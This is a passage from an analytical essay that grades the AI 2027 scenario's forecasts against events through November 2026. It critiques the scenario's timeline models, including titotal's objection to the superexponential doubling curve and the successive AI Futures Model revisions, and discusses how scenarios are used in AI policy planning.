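| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Growing | Probably no substantial growth since February 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was 72% when the team made its forecast. The team expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.5. Total computing capacity grew roughly on schedule, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found no sign that any company had trained a model using substantially more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure about this because companies keep the figures secret.

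The grade for time horizons depends on whether the forecast is taken to be the team's model or the graph they published. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon as the length of programming task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model, but at 66% of the pace shown by the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The 66% grade is fairer because readers saw the graph.

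The team also found that AI was speeding up AI software research less than the scenario assumed, largely because they had overestimated the speed-up at the starting date. This matters more than a missed benchmark because the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up.

The overall pace also depends on how the team averages its results. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave 58–66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If all seven of those were on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 50%, averaging the 15 predictions would give 73%, while averaging the five categories would give 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably preferred to average by category, even though it made their scenario look worse, because they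 care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies have.

In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. By August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had by then dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% may therefore be partly due to the change in the set of predictions, as well as to faster progress.

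### Five months ahead?

In November 2026 the team reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that one important part of the scenario was running early. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this the team calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a level that the scenario reaches five months later.

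On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. At the low end, the five-month lead would shrink and might become a delay.

The result also surprised the team. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. This is a reason to doubt both the model and the estimate, which concerns a single company and has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had missed and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main findings.

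The five-month lead applies to only one quantity, so it doesn't replace the 70–90% average. In August the team still rated AI's contribution to software research as far behind the scenario. The November figure covers AI progress as a whole, so the two are not directly comparable, but such a large change in three months suggests that nobody can yet measure AI's contribution well.

The team nevertheless changed its forecasts a great deal, mainly because of METR's report. All its members now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds in August that it would arrive before 2029.

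### What outside graders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, published in October 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario. The AI 2027 team had forecast a score of 65% by August on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. One model scored about 62% on an updated version of the test at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later.

For SWE-bench Verified, the reviewer used a score of 82%, which a model had reached by making many attempts at each problem and choosing among them. A commenter doubted that this score should count and calculated that, even if it did, the score had risen by 12 points in six months instead of 15 points in five. That is 2 points a month instead of 3, or a third slower. The reviewer called this result "one month late", while the commenter called it "a third slower". Over the remaining two years of the scenario, these two descriptions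 lead to very different dates.

A consultant with no connection to the AI 2027 team tracked 53 predictions and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 as *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026).

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Of the tracker's 53 predictions, 27 (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% without the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. The tracker's author writes that most predictions about AI's capabilities are behind schedule, but only four of the 53 have that status. Some late predictions are presumably listed as "emerging", which makes the table look better than the written verdict. AI agents collect the evidence, and the author approves each change of status. The author also uses the AI Futures Project's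 grades as a reference, so the tracker is not fully independent of them.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked on the original project and expected slower progress. A year later, they found the parallels between the scenario and events unnerving, and moved their forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031. They admitted they had no way to measure how many details of a story were right.

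### Technology and politics

Both outside gradings from April 2026 emphasise hacking. In the scenario, AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported the same thing that month about Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws. The company gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. *AI 2027 Tracker* puts this about a year ahead of the scenario and concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so the result shows that AI's abilities developed unevenly, with hacking ahead of the scenario and some benchmark results behind it.

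Political predictions are harder to grade, because a reader who looks for parallels after the event can find them in many different outcomes. The scenario has the US Defense Department expanding its contracts with OpenBrain in early 2026, and people sympathetic to AI safety losing influence in 2027. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the department's demands, and a federal judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch treats these events as a close parallel to the scenario. But in the scenario, OpenBrain works closely with the government and individuals are pushed out, whereas the real government tried to exclude a whole company.

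The team's clearer political forecasts did worse. They expected the Chinese government to bring its AI companies together and prioritize acquiring computing power by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this doesn't seem to have happened. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. Their largest numerical error was on public interest in AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They did better on the technical gap with China. The scenario has Chinese models about six months behind, and one measure put the real gap at four months.

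AI 2027 also underestimated competition within the United States. The scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of 3–9 months over its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the real leading company was at most two months ahead. This could matter later in the scenario, because a company with a small lead has less time to slow down for safety.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the same weakness, and so did Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000, which were best on computing and worst on politics. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power, revenue and benchmark scores from past trends, but not decisions made by a few leaders.

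### Forecasters who wrote no story

If writing a detailed scenario improves forecasting, people who write one should forecast better than people who only answer questions. A survey allows a rough comparison. AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers.

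| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

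The survey and AI 2027 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Both overestimated programming scores and public concern. The survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median answers had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%.

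AI 2027 did much better than the survey on revenue, but it had the advantage of being published a few months later. The survey's organisers had also given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the survey's error, because even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $19 billion.

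The people surveyed also had much in common with the scenario's authors. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the scenario would do against forecasts by people with different views about AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers a wider range of forecasters over 18 months.

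| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading company's revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | AI 2027 | About $65 billion |
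| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI researchers, median | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

That ranking depends on the AI Futures Project's own figure of 70–90%, and the other forecasters answered different questions. A period of fast progress also makes everyone who expected it look accurate, whatever their reasons. Emissions, for example, followed the high climate scenarios from 1999 to 2012, but then their growth slowed. Still, many well-informed people could have predicted progress as fast as AI 2027 did, and few did so. Todd had tried to allow for both the recent trend and the slower one before it, and found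 that AI had stayed on the faster trend.

### What twenty months can test

Simple rules would have predicted some outcomes about as well as the scenario did, or better. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple each year, and tripling gives $16.5 billion for 2025. The scenario's $18 billion was only slightly closer to the actual $20 billion. For SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, a forecast of no change would have been 2.5 points too low, while the scenario was 10.5 points too high. Nobody has made such a comparison for all of the scenario's predictions.

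The 15 numerical predictions in the February grading also provide fewer than 15 independent tests, because computing power, benchmark scores and revenue tend to rise together.

The team grades its own predictions, so it decides which ones to keep, how to weight them and what counts as a success. It has published its spreadsheet and reported results that make the scenario look bad, and the outside reviews broadly agree with its grades. The grades would still be more convincing if the list of predictions and their weights were fixed in advance and the graders had no part in the scenario.

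The pace measure has a deeper limitation because it treats the scenario's speed as a perturbed parameter. Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimates how fast they are moving, and adjusts his forecast to match. This works if the scenario has the right structure. If AI research hits a bottleneck that the scenario leaves out, progress could match the scenario closely until then but never reach the takeoff, much as the rabbits on the island grew almost exponentially in number until food ran short.

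The team and its critics disagree mostly about years that no one can grade yet. One sceptical commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected most of the scenario's technical developments up to the end of 2026, and disagreed only from early 2027, when OpenBrain's AI can do AI research with little human help. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the view that the scenario's early pace was absurd, but weak evidence against this commenter's view. METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration is more relevant to the disagreement about 2027, but it is among the least certain figures in the record.

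## Varying the assumptions of an AI scenario

AI 2027 came with a numerical model for estimating when AI could take over programming. Anyone can change the model's assumptions and see how far the estimated date moves. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and had revised its forecasts three more times by November 2026.

### The model published with AI 2027

The model gives a date for the "superhuman coder". This is an AI as useful to its developer as making every programmer as good as the company's best, then having 30 copies of each, all working 30 times as fast. The simpler of two versions extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons:

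1. Start from the time horizon of the best AI in early 2025, 15 minutes.
2. Choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. Assume that the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months. Give about a 40% chance that every later doubling takes equally long, and about the same chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before.
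4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the total, because better AI speeds up AI research.
6. Repeat with many different parameter values to get a range of dates.

The authors preferred the other version, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on a set of machine-learning tasks, then adds time for AI to gain the skills that those tasks don't test.

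### A curve that fixes the date in advance

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind AI 2027's timeline models. He mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, and infinitely many of them take a total of only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, regardless of where it starts or how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

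The table shows the effect on Lifland's requirement of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, before steps 4 and 5.

| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting with an AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by 13 years if each doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. In the second case, the current state of AI hardly affects the result.

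The authors had not varied the 10%, although the result depends heavily on it. With 5%, the same calculation gives 51 months, and with 15% it gives 28. A graph on the AI 2027 website had a caption giving 15% rather than 10%, and titotal found that its curve didn't come from the model.

He also complained that the curves fitted past data badly. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put the gain from AI tools at 3–30%. In the "benchmarks and gaps" version, the authors had fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation instead used dates they had estimated themselves.

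METR had only 11 data points, so very different curves could fit them. To make this point, titotal drew six, none of which he endorsed:

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's six weeks | Reaches Lifland's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
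| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the fastest curves. But time horizons also grew faster than the long-run trend predicted, from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about three hours in April 2026. They doubled roughly every four months, which is close to the fast growth of 2024–25. Growth that eventually levels off at ten hours would have looked much the same so far.

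### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments, agreeing that the graph misrepresented their model and dropping one of their arguments for faster doublings. They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland had already built a revised version that varied the 10%. It moved the median to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

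They continued to defend the faster curve, arguing that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten may require many. titotal answered that on this curve, time horizons grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. This part of the model excludes AI's help with research, and he couldn't see what else would change so much in that time.

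They also disagreed about whether a model with so little data behind it was worth publishing. Lifland called it the "least bad" one available, and said that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning. He accepted that its many freely chosen parameters were a reason to distrust the forecasts. One commenter said that if the authors picked a sensitive function and chose parameters by intuition, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Another saw the model as a check that the authors' beliefs didn't contradict known trends. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the criticism but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

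I find titotal's objection to the curve convincing.

New data can't improve a model much if its starting point barely affects its output. But his objection doesn't show that the date was wrong, and he advised preferring plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions in December. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The model works with "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. To get a date, the forecaster takes these steps:

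1. Estimate how time horizons have grown with effective compute.
2. Choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and work out the effective compute required to reach it.
3. Enter projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff.
4. Simulate progress. Better AI automates more of the coding, which speeds up software research, but new ideas get harder to find and experiments need scarce computing power.
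5. Record when effective compute reaches the required level.

Later stages cover "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then the move to superintelligence.

The date still depends heavily on whether doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and reports that changing this assumption alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed constant doubling times and kept his other settings, the date became five years later, 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030 even if doubling times stayed constant.

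METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a fraction f of the research work almost instantly, and people do the rest, research labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032. The two parameters that matter most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more of the work.

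Thomas Kwa concluded that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2036 under any reasonable model, unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. But he built his model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and based it on the AI Futures Model, so the two models are not independent. By making an exception for hitting a wall, his conclusion also excludes the structural error that would matter most.

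### Four revisions in a year

The table gives median dates, except in the last row, which is for a harder milestone, an AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model structure |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and parameter values |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating the date |
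| November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration |

**December 2025.** With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years | Structure, including a corrected bug |
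| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year | Structure |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Inputs |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Parameters |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The old model also left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. Changing the model's parameters would not have fixed this.

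Lifland had partly allowed for such errors. In April 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected the model had unknown faults. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that his median for AGI was then 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 by January 2026. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the same nine months.

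*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) kept the earlier structure but added new AI systems and METR's revised time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a new judgement about what the data meant, and at four months per doubling it shortens his forecast by about six months.

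In August 2026, the team added two ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest uplift calculation in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has three parameters. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

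| Changed assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4. Measuring current uplift better would therefore narrow the forecast more than arguing further about what an automated coder needs.

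Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him slightly more confident in them. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the team admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who wants an unconditional forecast has to allow for governments or companies slowing it down.

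**November 2026.** Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic by forecasting the date in several ways, including these:

| Method | AI able to replace human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
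| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method is similar to how climate modellers give more weight to settings that reproduce the past. But an acceleration this large had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the runs that match it have unusual settings, and they may match for the wrong reasons if the model's structure is wrong. Requiring the runs to also match a lower estimate for May gave a later date.

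In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra also took METR's report as evidence of a large acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post before publication, so her reading is not fully independent of theirs.

Correcting the model moved the forecasts later, and new evidence then moved them earlier again. The old model's date for the superhuman coder may prove closer than its replacement's, but that would not show that the old model's structure was right.

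### What a policymaker can take from the dates

Suppose a government is considering a programme that will produce nothing useful until the spring of 2030. In their August forecasts, Kokotajlo put the chance that the automated coder would arrive after that at about 10%, and Lifland put it at nearly 50%. They used the same model and largely the same evidence, but the programme could look almost pointless with Kokotajlo's parameters and worthwhile with Lifland's.

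Other decisions are less sensitive to the date. A government that needs three years to develop a way of verifying an AI treaty would have good reason to start at once under either forecast. Varying the parameters can show which decisions depend on the date, even if it can't settle the date.

### Is the scenario too smooth?

In AI 2027, no war, financial crash or political upheaval delays AI research before the takeoff. Some critics find this unrealistic because shocks are more likely to slow AI down than to speed it up. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, and few events could speed up research as much as that would slow it. titotal warned that progress could stall, restart and stall again in ways that neat curves don't capture.

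Adding a particular shock to a scenario wouldn't necessarily make it more likely. Suppose there are eight possible shocks, each with an independent 15% chance. The scenario with no shocks has a 27% chance (0.85^8), while a scenario in which only one particular shock happens has about a 5% chance. The scenario with no shocks will still be wrong almost three times in four. If each shock adds nine months, the average delay is about 11 months.

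It therefore makes sense to keep the scenario simple and account for delays in the forecast. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from the model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo instead widened his range in both directions.

Shocks also don't always take effect quickly. If a war stopped chip production, AI companies could keep using the chips they already had, so research might not slow for some time. The largest surprise for the team so far, METR's estimate of November 2026, pointed to faster progress. The objection is a good reason not to treat the scenario's dates as a median, but it doesn't show that the median should be much later.

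### Writing out how a policy would work

Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his team wrote the AI 2027 scenario because few others tried to follow events all the way through. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* similarly recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests.

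The project argues that this exposes weaknesses that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. For example, retraining displaced workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but it might fail in a scenario where AI can also do the new jobs. Legal liability for AI companies might prevent some harmful products, but it would do little in the part of AI 2027 where OpenBrain must choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China.

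While writing the scenario, the team also found a flaw in its own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. Much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement didn't exist, so the team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

This example is useful, but it comes from the project itself, and a good reviewer might have found the same gap without a scenario. The project compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should require but which doesn't guarantee a good building. It also acknowledges that readers may argue over minor details, busy officials may not have time for a long story, and writers may become too confident or anchor on one future. It therefore recommends checking policies in many plausible worlds.

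One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't reliably follow their country's interests. An author replied that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour but should then explain why people would behave that way. Another commenter argued that many scenarios fail because they assume someone has the authority to order a pause or enforce an agreement when nobody does.

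Supporters of a policy can write a scenario in which every government reacts conveniently, and opponents can do the reverse. The test would be harder to pass if critics wrote the other side's moves, as opposing teams do in a war game.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, its next big scenario after AI 2027. It is a recommendation, whereas the team wrote AI 2027 as a forecast. The project had announced that the new scenario would show roughly how the US government should act as AI takes off and include policy proposals. In November, when Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, they referred readers to AI 2040 for a description of the agreement.

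If governments ignore the plan, the scenario won't come true, but that won't count as a forecasting error. Critics can still test the plan's assumptions, such as inspectors' ability to detect a secret AI project. Readers should keep the plan's feasibility separate from its likelihood, since a detailed account of a successful treaty may make such a treaty seem more probable.

### Projects without a single baseline

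Other groups write several scenarios and treat none of them as the reference. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly for their variety, so that policymakers could look for measures that work in all of them. Each has a year-by-year storyline, and CFG gives several possible endings.

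*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. Even with only two possible outcomes for each uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations, so five scenarios leave most of them out. The scenarios also overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to include parts of each, which makes them hard to score or assign probabilities to. Like many emissions baselines, they leave out new government policy so that officials can test its effects.

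*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes the approach of the research group Convergence Analysis. It argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, and recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures as a complement to forecasting. This avoids dependence on one story, but planners still have to decide which futures are plausible and how much weight to give each.

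In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Given the disagreement among experts, they favour policies such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and better reporting of AI incidents, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong.

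This approach closely resembles robust decision making, and it works well for measures that people on both sides support. It helps less with a pause or tight restrictions on who may develop advanced AI. Kokotajlo's team thinks a pause may be necessary to prevent catastrophe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power and make society less resilient. A government can't avoid that choice by looking for a policy that suits both views, because doing nothing also means betting on one of them.

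### Have decision-makers acted on the scenarios?

AI 2027 reached people in power. US Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read it, and team members gave talks at OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Kokotajlo says the team talks to people in government, though he ranks this below getting the ideas right and explaining them to a wide audience.

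None of this shows that an official changed a decision because of the scenario. GO-Science's scenarios are better evidence that a government finds the method useful, since it commissioned them to test policy, but this doesn't show that it acted on them. The clearest report of anyone acting on AI 2027 comes from titotal, who wrote that he had seen people base life decisions on it, which he thought was a mistake.
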